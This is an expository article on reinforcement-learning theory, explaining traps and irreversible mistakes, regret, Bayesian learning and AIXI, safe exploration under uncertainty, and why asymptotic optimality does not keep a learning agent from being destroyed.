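# Traps, irreversible mistakes and why asymptotic optimality does not make a learning agent safe

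## How a learning agent is modelled when it cannot start again

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error how to earn a numerical reward. Such an agent does not know at first how its environment responds to its actions, so it has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Exploring usually means giving up some reward now in the hope of more later. Some actions, however, have results that nothing can undo. A trap is a situation from which no later behaviour can regain the long-run reward that was available before. An agent that has only one life in one world cannot test whether an action leads into a trap and then start again if it does.

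Most of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter has developed since 2000, drops the assumption. A typical guarantee in this theory is asymptotic optimality, which means roughly that the agent eventually acts as well as any agent could from the situation it has reached. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the world the agent is in, an agent with this guarantee in every computable world will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Understanding why requires the model behind the guarantee.

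The fullest account of the model is Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The model has to cover learners that may not be able to recover from a mistake. Leike contrasts a program that can replay an Atari game after losing, and so has little need for caution, with a robot that drives off a cliff and may be too damaged to learn anything from it.

### Actions, histories and policies

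Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Then the next step begins. The full record up to that point is the history:

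$$h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \; a_2 o_2 r_2 \; \ldots \; a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns a history into odds for the next action, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that turns a history and an action into odds for the next observation and reward, $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, the one the agent is actually in. Multiplying the two rules together step by step gives the probability of any history:

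$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}) \, \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$$

A learning agent has one fixed policy, which fully specifies how it learns. The policy takes the whole history as its input, so it can prescribe experiments for the first hundred steps and something quite different afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues describe an environment that gives no reward unless the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current step. A short program can compute this environment, even though no finite list of situations can describe it.

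### Value and the effective horizon

Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity, so the theory gives each step $k$ a discount weight $\gamma_k$ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left( \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right)$$

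The value is the weighted average reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows $\pi$, with near steps normally weighted more than distant ones. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without the division, every policy's value would shrink to 0 as time passed, and any statement about the long run would be trivially true. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can reach from that history.

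The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. How far ahead does such an agent look? The effective horizon answers this:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min \{ k : \Gamma_{t+k} / \Gamma_t \le \varepsilon \}$$

The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Ignoring everything beyond it changes a value by at most $\varepsilon$. All but 1 per cent of the weight falls within the next 459 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$, and within the next 44 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Under geometric discounting the horizon never changes, but other schemes make it grow. If the weight of step $k$ is $1/k^2$, the 1 per cent horizon is about 99 times the agent's age, so at step 1,000 it is about 99,000 steps. This growth matters for recovery from mistakes because a longer horizon gives the benefits of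 a repair more time to outweigh the reward lost in making it.

### The special case with a visible state

Textbooks usually begin with a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a table giving the probability of each next state for each current state and action, and a reward function. The agent sees the state, which contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the agent can forget how it got there. The MDPs that matter here have finitely many states. If the agent sees only clues to the state, the process is a partially observable MDP.

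Any environment can formally be modelled as a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states by treating each history as a state. But then no state occurs twice, and the standard algorithms for MDPs rely on visiting every state many times. The general theory uses histories directly and lacks three conveniences of the textbook setting.

An environment defined on histories does not assume that the agent can observe the full state. In Leike's example, a shopper in a supermarket cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember. The model does not assume resets either. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that their reader can never return to the state before reading their words. They add that without resets, an agent cannot estimate a policy's expected reward by running it repeatedly from the same start,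 unless it can reliably reverse its actions. The model also drops stationarity, the assumption that the rules stay the same. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on systems that keep learning after release, give the example of a recommendation system whose repeated suggestions change its users' tastes. Hardware also ages and markets shift. An environment defined on histories can include all of this, since its response may depend on anything that has happened so far.

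Results about MDPs often assume that the environment is ergodic, which Cohen and colleagues describe as meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. An agent in such an environment faces no real danger, because it can always get back to any state it has left.

### Traps and regret in a small example

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a two-state MDP to show what ergodicity excludes. In the first state, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there. Action $b$ moves the agent to the second state, where every action gives a reward of 0 and the agent can never leave.

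Regret measures what a mistake like that costs. It is the reward a reference policy would have earned from the start, minus the reward the agent earned. With the best policy for the true environment as the reference, the regret of $\pi$ over $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \, \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left( \sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t \right) - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left( \sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t \right)$$

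Suppose the agent takes $a$ for nine steps and $b$ at step 10, and gets no reward from step 10 onward. Over 1,000 steps it earns 9. Taking $a$ throughout would have earned 1,000, so the regret is 991. Over $m$ steps the regret is $m - 9$, which grows linearly with time, and the average loss per step approaches 1, the worst possible. If $a$ instead led back out of the second state, with no reward for the step spent returning, an agent that made the same mistake, went straight back and then kept taking $a$ would lose two steps' reward, and its regret would stay at 2 however long it ran.

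Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. The reward in a trap need not be 0. For example, a state that gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever is a trap if the agent could have received 1 per step.

Discounting can reduce the loss from a distant trap. At the first step of the example, the policy that will take $b$ at step 10 has value $1 - \gamma^9$, while the policy that always takes $a$ has value 1. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the first value is about 0.09. For $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 0.998, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid the trap at step 10. Kosoy measures regret in discounted reward and lets $\gamma$ approach 1, which removes this effect because the loss, $\gamma^9$, also approaches 1.

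Some ways of measuring regret can hide a trap. Many regret bounds divide time into episodes. Some assume that the world returns to its initial state after each episode. Others compare the agent, in each episode, with a policy that acts optimally from then on but starts from the situation the agent's earlier actions produced. Kosoy points out that with this second kind of bound, an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret, because in every later episode the comparison policy starts in the trap too.

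After step 10 in the example, no policy can earn any reward, so the agent's value and the optimal value are both 0. As Cohen and colleagues remark, an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally. Asymptotic optimality concerns the gap between the two values, which is zero here even though the agent has the worst possible rate of regret.

An agent that knew the rules of this small world would never take $b$. The learning agent does not know them, and $b$ would be the right choice in a world with the two actions swapped.

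### Learning with a mixture of environments

How should an agent act when it does not know which environment it is in? The Bayesian answer is to list the candidates and give each one a starting weight $w_\nu$ greater than zero, with the weights adding up to at most 1. These starting weights are the prior. The agent predicts with the weighted average, or mixture, written $\xi$:

$$\xi(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

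After each step it updates the weights by a rule that Aslanides, Leike and Hutter set out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey with experiments. Let $p_\nu$ be the probability that candidate $\nu$ gave to what happened, and $p_\xi$ the probability that the mixture gave to it. The candidate's new weight is then

$$w_\nu \cdot \frac{p_\nu}{p_\xi}$$

Suppose two candidates have weight 0.5 each. Some action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 under the first candidate and 0.6 under the second, and otherwise gives 0. The mixture probability of a reward of 1 is therefore 0.75. If the action gives 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. If it then gives 0, which had probability 0.22 under the updated mixture, the weights become about 0.27 and 0.73. If a candidate gave probability zero to what happened, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

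All this assumes that the true environment is somewhere on the list. The general theory makes the list very long: every environment that a computer program could generate. Leike considers the assumption weak at that point, since the current theories of physics are themselves computable. (The formal class is slightly wider, and includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.)

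A prior is universal if it gives every one of these environments a positive weight. The usual choice goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s and sets $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The lengths depend on the programming language, so there are many universal priors, and some of them produce very bad agents.

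AIXI is the agent that maximises value in the mixture under a universal prior:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

To choose an action, AIXI considers every observation and reward that might follow, weighted by their probability under $\xi$, then the best action it could take after each of those, and so on into the future. The plan also accounts for how these observations and rewards would change the weights in $\xi$. AIXI therefore includes what it would learn from an action in that action's value, and it explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its total reward.

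No computer can run AIXI exactly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, still find it a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven systems. Leike recommends reading it as a description of such systems that leaves out the computational detail, not as a plan for building one. AIXI is optimal in the exact sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may do better in any particular environment.

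### What an agent learns about actions it does not take

Bayesian learning comes with a strong guarantee about prediction. Leike shows that for any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ on the list,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1, when the agent follows $\pi$. The agent comes to predict correctly how much reward its own way of acting will bring. The proof rests on a simple fact: the mixture never gives an event less than $w_\mu$ times the probability that the true environment gives it, so the mixture cannot go on being badly wrong forever.

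This is on-policy prediction, which concerns what follows from the actions the agent actually takes. The guarantee does not cover off-policy prediction, which concerns what would have followed from other actions, because the agent collects no evidence about them. The agent can estimate the value of its own policy exactly and still never try a much better one, because it wrongly believes that policy to be worse.

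A variant of the small example shows that an agent can perfectly predict the results of the action it takes while learning nothing about the one it avoids. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. The agent considers two environments. In the first, taking $b$ leads to a reward of 0 forever, and in the second it leads to 1 forever. If the agent gives the second environment weight $w$, it values taking $b$ now at $w$ and taking $a$ forever at 0.6. With $w = 0.5$, it takes $a$ and receives 0.6. This reward is certain in both environments, so the update multiplies each weight by 1. After a million steps, the agent predicts the results of $a$ perfectly, but $w$ is still 0.5.

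Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe AIXI's exploration in general as directed by its prior and liable to stop too early. Here, an agent that stops early loses 0.4 per step if $b$ was the good action, but avoids the trap if $b$ was the trap. With $w = 0.7$, the agent takes $b$ at the first step and immediately learns which world it is in, but it can't use that knowledge if $b$ was the trap.

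## Why experience cannot show an agent where its irreversible mistakes lie

The Bayesian agent that took $b$ learned which environment it was in only by taking an irreversible step. No learning algorithm could have found out sooner, and two environments are enough to show this.

### Two environments with the actions swapped

In the earlier two-state example, $a$ always gives 1 and a single $b$ is fatal. This is the $a$-safe environment, and the $b$-safe environment is the same with the two actions swapped. Kosoy points out that if the agent does not know the rules in advance, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of these environments.

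The proof takes a few lines. At step 1 the history is empty in both environments, so a policy gives the first action the same odds in both. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes $b$ first, and let the run last $T$ steps. In the $a$-safe environment, an agent that starts with $b$ earns 0 where it could have earned $T$, so its expected regret is at least $pT$. In the $b$-safe environment, starting with $a$ is just as costly and has probability $1-p$, so the expected regret there is at least $(1-p)T$. In the worse of the two environments the regret is therefore at least

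$$\max\{p,\, 1-p\}\, T \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2}$$

The argument holds regardless of the agent's memory, computing power or method of learning, because the agent has to choose before it has any data.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, prove a version for any number of actions. They pick a first action that the agent chooses with probability $p$ and build an environment that punishes the agent at every later step if it takes that action, whatever it does afterwards. No other first action is punished. The expected regret over $T$ steps is about $pT$. One of $k$ actions must have a probability of at least $1/k$, so for any agent there is an environment with a single fatal action in which the expected regret is at least about $T/k$. If only one of the $k$ actions were safe, the worst-case regret would be at least $(1-1/k)T$, or 90 per cent of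 all reward when there are ten actions.

### Randomising and waiting

An agent that tosses a fair coin has $p = 1/2$ and an expected regret of $T/2$ in both environments, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. In any single run, though, its regret is either 0 or $T$, with equal probability. The coin toss keeps the expected regret at $T/2$ even if an opponent who knows the policy picks the environment to hurt the agent, but it gives the agent no information about which action is the trap.

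Waiting does not help the agent tell the two environments apart. Suppose it also has an action $c$ that gives no reward and changes nothing. While the agent takes $c$, each observation has the same probability in both environments, so every history does as well. After $k$ steps of waiting, the agent faces the same choice, with the same probability of being in each environment and $k$ fewer steps in which to earn reward.

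Suppose instead that $c$ gives 0.6 per step. An agent that takes $c$ forever loses 0.4 per step in either environment, so its regret is $0.4T$. This is less than $T/2$ but still linear, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret over the two environments. If a policy waits $k$ steps and then chooses between $a$ and $b$, the waiting adds at least $0.8k$ to the sum of its regrets in the two environments, and the choice adds at least $T-k$. Since $k \le T$, the sum is at least $0.8T$, so one of the two regrets is at least $0.4T$.

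Waiting would help if the two environments produced different observations. If a lamp showed green in the $a$-safe environment and red in the $b$-safe one, the agent could tell them apart with a single look, even though both contain a trap. A trap prevents learning only when the agent has no safe way to tell it from a good action.

### Heaven or Hell, and priors that no agent can learn

Hutter called an example of this kind "HeavenHell" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). In one environment, the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and a second environment reverses the outcomes. Hutter used the pair to explain why the strong results for prediction do not carry over to action. When an agent only predicts a sequence, a wrong guess leaves the sequence unchanged, and Solomonoff's method has an error bound that depends on the true environment only through its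 complexity. Both HeavenHell environments are about as simple as an environment can be, yet an agent can still receive 0 reward forever in one of them, so no useful bound for acting agents can depend on complexity alone.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the same difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem and applies it to any action the agent has not explored. Such an action might lead to permanent high reward or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Even after a million steps, an agent still faces this problem with every action it has never taken.

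Learning theory has a name for the classes of environments in which this happens. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an expository article, defines a class as learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that for every environment $\nu$ in the class

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma, \nu, \gamma) = 0$$

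Here regret is the loss in discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret from a finite period of exploration approaches 0, but the regret from falling into a trap does not.

The Bayesian regret is the average of the regrets in the separate environments, weighted by a prior. If the class is countable and every environment has positive weight, the Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when the regret in each environment does. If the average goes to zero, each regret must too, because regrets are never negative and each has a fixed positive weight. Conversely, if each regret goes to zero, so does the average. A finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, and the rest can add only a little because no regret exceeds 1.

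If the prior gives the $a$-safe environment weight $w_a$ and the $b$-safe one weight $w_b$, the Bayesian regret is at least $p\,w_a + (1-p)\,w_b$, which is never less than the smaller weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, every policy has a Bayesian regret of at least 0.1, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. Theorists call a prior like this unlearnable. A universal prior is also unlearnable, because a short program can compute either environment, so both have positive weight.

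If any family of policies learns a countable class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policies, which minimise Bayesian regret, learn it too. AIXI's failure to learn every environment is therefore not a flaw in how it learns. An agent can still be Bayes-optimal when the class is unlearnable, but how it acts near a possible trap then depends on its prior.

### What survival is evidence for

An agent that has done something many times without harm has learned something. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, put the question to surgeons who report a series of operations with no complications. They recommend a rule from the statistician James Hanley: if an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. The 3 comes from asking how large the risk $r$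 could be before a clean record became a 1-in-20 surprise:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 safe exposures, the agent can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per exposure is at most 0.3 per cent. This bound is useful, but it gives limited assurance to an agent that will face many more exposures. If the risk were 0.07 per cent, about half of all agents would survive 1,000 exposures, so a clean record does not rule out that risk. About half of the survivors would then be trapped during the next 1,000.

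The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same each time and independent of what came before. This fails when parts wear out, because if each use weakens a part, 1,000 safe uses may have brought its failure closer. A surgeon who loses a patient can learn from the death and operate again, but when an agent can be destroyed only once, any record it can consult contains no case of its own destruction, whether its habits are safe or not.

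For an action the agent has never taken, $n$ is 0 and the rule gives no limit. Safe steps with $a$ give no evidence about $b$ unless the agent has reason to think the two actions are connected. It often does. For example, a gentle push on a lever usually gives some evidence about a hard push. The harder case is therefore an agent that can run small, safe experiments on what it is unsure about.

### Evidence has to arrive before commitment

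*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses this case. The agent considers several models of its environment and must be safe under all of them, meaning that under each model the probability of ever violating a safety limit is at most $\eta$. The paper measures the agent's regret against an oracle, a policy that knows the true model and has to be safe only under that one. The agent may use any learning rule.

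Suppose one model is true and a rival model is still plausible. Saligrama defines commitment as the first action that would leave no safe continuation if the rival were true. The agent has to choose this action before it sees the result, so only earlier evidence can justify it. The precommitment information $I$ is the most evidence against the rival that a safe agent can expect to gather before committing. This evidence is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the true model and the rival give to the record. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.7.

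In the examples Saligrama works through, the regret over $T$ steps satisfies

$$R_T \;\ge\; G_T \left( \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-I} - \alpha \right) - \zeta_T$$

where $G_T$ is the reward that the agent can reach only by committing, $\alpha$ is the highest probability of committing that safety allows if the rival is true, and $\zeta_T$ is a small correction for runs that break the safety limit. The reasoning behind the bound is short. The decision to commit depends only on the record so far. If the two models give similar probabilities to every such record, then commitment has a similar probability under both. Safety makes it rare under the rival, so it must be fairly rare under the truth as well, and each run without it forgoes $G_T$.

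### A device that may be worn

Saligrama's main illustration is a device with limited thermal headroom. At each step the agent picks a power level $u$ between 0 and 1 and receives $u$ as its reward. The headroom starts at $d_0$ and falls by $\theta u^2$ at each step, where $\theta$ is the amount of wear, and it must never drop below zero. The agent cannot see the headroom, only a reading equal to $\theta u$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A healthy device has $\theta = 0$ and can run at full power forever.

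Suppose $d_0 = 10$, $\sigma = 1$, the horizon is 1,000,000 steps, and the alternative to a healthy device is a worn one with $\theta = 1$. An oracle that knows the device is healthy earns 1,000,000. An agent that must stay safe in case the device is worn has to keep the sum of its squared power levels at or below 10. It earns the most by running at about 0.003 throughout, which yields roughly 3,160.

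Within that limit, the agent can gain at most 5 nats of information, because a reading at power $u$ yields $u^2/2$ nats. Ten steps at full power yield 0.5 nats each, and a million steps at about 0.003 yield the same total. The agent cannot find a test that gives more information for the same wear, because both grow in proportion to $u^2$.

Saligrama sets the tolerated risk at $\eta = 1/T^2$, which here is one in a trillion. The bound then stays above zero until the precommitment information reaches $2\ln T - \ln 2$, or about 27 nats, but the agent can get only 5. A longer horizon widens this gap. At a billion steps, the agent needs about 41 nats and can still get only 5.

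The formula above understates the unavoidable loss. With $I = 5$, it shows only that at least 0.34 per cent of the gap, about 3,400 in reward, must be lost. Saligrama also proves an exact version, which compares the two probabilities of commitment directly and raises the figure to about 80 per cent with these numbers. The unavoidable loss is higher still, because a test that used all ten full-power readings and wrongly cleared a worn device only once in a trillion times would clear fewer than one healthy device in 10,000.

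Much of this severity comes from tolerating so little risk. If the agent may accept a 1 per cent chance of ruining a worn device, the bound no longer rules anything out, and the agent could use the same ten readings to clear a healthy device about 80 per cent of the time. The strict tolerance is natural for a lasting guarantee, because the effect of violations on expected reward then vanishes as the horizon grows. But the difficulty lies in becoming nearly certain, so a designer who can accept a modest fixed risk faces an easier problem.

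Small changes to the device can also remove the obstacle. If the headroom recovers by 0.001 per step, the available information grows in proportion to time, while the amount required grows only with the logarithm of time. The agent could then gather the evidence it needs in about 45,000 of its million steps. Another option is to replace the sensor with an equally noisy gauge that reads the remaining headroom. One step at full power lowers the headroom of a worn device by 1 and leaves that of a healthy one unchanged. The agent can then switch off and read the gauge repeatedly, gaining half a nat each time, so about 55 readings suffice. Waiting works in this case because the safe experiment has a lasting effect that the agent can keep observing.

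### Experiments that are safe, repeatable and informative

Saligrama proves a positive result for agents that can learn about a danger while acting cautiously. In the example, a vehicle starts each episode at a distance $D$ from a wall. Its braking strength $\theta$ is unknown but lies in a known range. The agent chooses an initial speed, receives that speed as its reward, and then brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$ the vehicle needs a distance of $v^2/(2\theta)$ to stop, so the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2D\theta}$. Every stop gives a noisy measurement of $\theta$, and the vehicle then returns to the start.

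The agent begins at the speed that is safe for the weakest brakes in the range. After each stop it computes a lower confidence limit for $\theta$, a value that the true braking strength very probably exceeds, and uses the speed that is safe for that value. The margin of error after $t$ measurements shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the speed the agent gives up shrinks with it. The total loss over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$, which is sublinear. The probability that the agent ever hits the wall during the run is at most $1/T^2$.

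The agent needs the confidence margin because, if it used its average measurement, it would overestimate the brakes half the time and hit the wall each time it did. More data would make the overestimates smaller but not less frequent. Such an agent has an 82 per cent probability of crashing by the eleventh episode. Saligrama simulated the cautious rule in 20,000 runs of 5,000 episodes and saw no crash.

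The example relies on returning the vehicle to the start after a safe stop, which an agent with only one life may not be able to do, but it never requires undoing a crash. A more restrictive assumption is that only one number is unknown and that the agent knows which direction is cautious. With several unknowns, an action that is cautious about one may be reckless about another.

Evidence can be useful even when it doesn't settle the question. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components is drifting towards its limit, and the agent has 36 rounds to inspect them one at a time with a noisy sensor. It must then divide its protection among the components it still suspects, and its output is inversely proportional to their number. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that suspects all eight averages an output of 0.16 per round, and one that knows which component is drifting averages 1. An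 agent that drops a suspect only on overwhelming evidence ends with an average of 3.6 suspects and averages 0.39 per round.

When no safe experiment gives enough evidence, an agent has to rely on something outside its own experience. Plaut and colleagues sort the options in the literature into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, and letting it ask for help. They place asymptotic optimality in the first group, because that criterion measures an agent's performance only from the situation it has already reached. Kosoy regards prior knowledge as a modest requirement, since people already have it for any task they can do. But much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to put into an algorithm, so Kosoy favours keeping a human in the loop.

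## What asymptotic optimality promises and which agents achieve it

With traps in the world, no learner can be sure of low regret. Asymptotic optimality is an easier standard, because it compares the agent's value only with the best value still attainable from the history the agent has produced. Write the gap between the two as

$$\Delta_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a strong and a weak version of the criterion in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, and later work added two more. Each version's condition must hold in every environment $\mu$ of the class, on the histories that arise when $\pi$ acts in $\mu$.

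| Version | Condition | Mistakes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 | Large gaps only finitely often |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 | Large gaps forever, on a vanishing share of steps |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ | Large gaps forever, with vanishing probability |
| Strong $\varepsilon$-version | $\limsup \Delta_t \le \varepsilon$ with probability 1 | A permanent gap of up to $\varepsilon$ |

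Strong asymptotic optimality implies both the weak version and the version in mean, but neither of those implies the other. None of the four versions requires the agent to approach optimal performance by a particular time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues point out in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that any finite initial period is irrelevant, so an asymptotically optimal agent can be "arbitrarily lazy".

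### Why an agent in hell counts as optimal

In the two-state example, an agent that takes the fatal action $b$ has a gap of 0 from the next step on, so it satisfies even strong asymptotic optimality, even though its regret grows linearly.

Every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over the pair of environments with the actions swapped. In either environment, an agent that takes the fatal action has a gap of 0 from then on, and an agent that never takes it earns the maximum. If the agent randomises, then in the runs where it survives, its probability of ever taking the fatal action necessarily shrinks to 0. The criterion therefore does not distinguish good policies from bad ones in the case where the choice matters most.

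When Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definitions, they remarked that an agent would count as optimal even if it actively steered into an inescapable "hell". They thought this seemed unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

### Mistakes that never stop

The versions do differ in environments where nothing is fatal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a two-armed bandit, an environment with two actions, or arms, one of which always pays 1 and the other always 0. Suppose a policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. It makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, with an average gap of about 0.00002, so it is weakly asymptotically optimal. But the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at each bad pull, or 0.1 for $\gamma = 0.9$, and the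 bad pulls never stop, so the policy is not strongly optimal. It is not optimal in mean either, because nothing here is random and the expected gap is therefore the same as the actual gap.

If the agent instead randomises, pulling the bad arm at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, it still makes infinitely many bad pulls, about 14 in the first million steps. But its value is an expectation taken before the random draw, so a possible bad pull lowers the value only in proportion to its probability. The gap at step $t$ is at most $1/t$, which goes to zero, so the policy is strongly asymptotically optimal even though it never stops exploring.

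### What can exist

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

Their proof starts from an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must have a value that approaches 1/2. After some step $T$, it can therefore never again take a block of consecutive "down" actions long enough to use up a quarter of its discount weight (29 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$), because that would lower its value to 3/8 or less. A second environment differs only after $T$, when a full block of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never completes a block, so its history is the same as before and its value stays at or below 1/2. Taking "down" throughout would have a value of at least 3/4.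 The gap is always at least 1/4, which, as Kim and Lee note, also rules out the $\varepsilon$-version for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

Whether a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ falls between steps $t$ and $2t$. To find out whether a long block of "down" has begun to yield reward, the agent would have to explore from step 1,000 to step 2,000, later from step 1,000,000 to step 2,000,000, and so on forever. Each period of exploration takes up half of the agent's steps so far, so the average gap cannot go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discounting. Under geometric discounting, the periods of exploration need not grow in proportion to the agent's age, and a weakly optimal policy exists.

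No computer can run that policy exactly. For any computable deterministic policy, a slightly longer program can define an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy's value is then always 0, although another policy could achieve 1. AIXI, which is not computable, also fails to be asymptotically optimal, because it stops exploring in some environments.

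### Why lone random steps are not enough

Exploring with probability $1/t$ works in the bandit because a single pull shows an arm's reward. Leike explains that in general environments an agent has to explore infinitely often for an entire effective horizon at a time, because it may reach a reward only after a long sequence of unpromising actions.

Suppose that from step 1,000 onwards two consecutive "down" actions unlock a high reward, and that the agent takes "down" only when it explores. The probability that it explores at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ is $1/(t(t+1))$. Adding this up over all steps from 1,000 onwards gives

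$$\sum_{t=1000}^{\infty} \frac{1}{t(t+1)} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

The agent will explore alone infinitely often but will, with at least 99.9 per cent probability, never make the two moves in a row. A sequence of 29 moves is far less likely.

The weakly optimal policy of Lattimore and Hutter explores in bursts for this reason. At step $k$ it starts a burst with probability $1/k$ and then picks actions at random for $\log k$ steps. Otherwise it goes through a fixed list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. The bursts become longer than any fixed horizon, so one of them eventually contains the right sequence of actions. But if that sequence has 29 actions, with two options for each, the agent would typically need a number of steps with more than 10,000 digits to perform it.

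### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, needs no separate exploration rule. Leike and colleagues analyse a version for general environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current Bayesian weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks slowly to zero.
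3. Draw again.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, the agent keeps each draw for 459 steps. It explores whenever the best policy for the drawn environment differs from what the agent would otherwise do.

Leike gives an intuition for why this leads to good behaviour. If the agent expects more reward from the drawn environment than the true one can give, it receives less than expected and that environment loses weight. An environment with too little reward may keep its weight when drawn, because the true environment can look identical while the agent follows the policy for the drawn one. But the agent sometimes draws good environments too, and the rewards it then receives count against the pessimistic ones. The full proof uses a different argument, because low rewards in a random environment may be bad luck. It establishes optimality in mean for any countable class of environments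 and any discount function. If mistakes are also recoverable, sublinear regret follows under mild conditions on the discounting.

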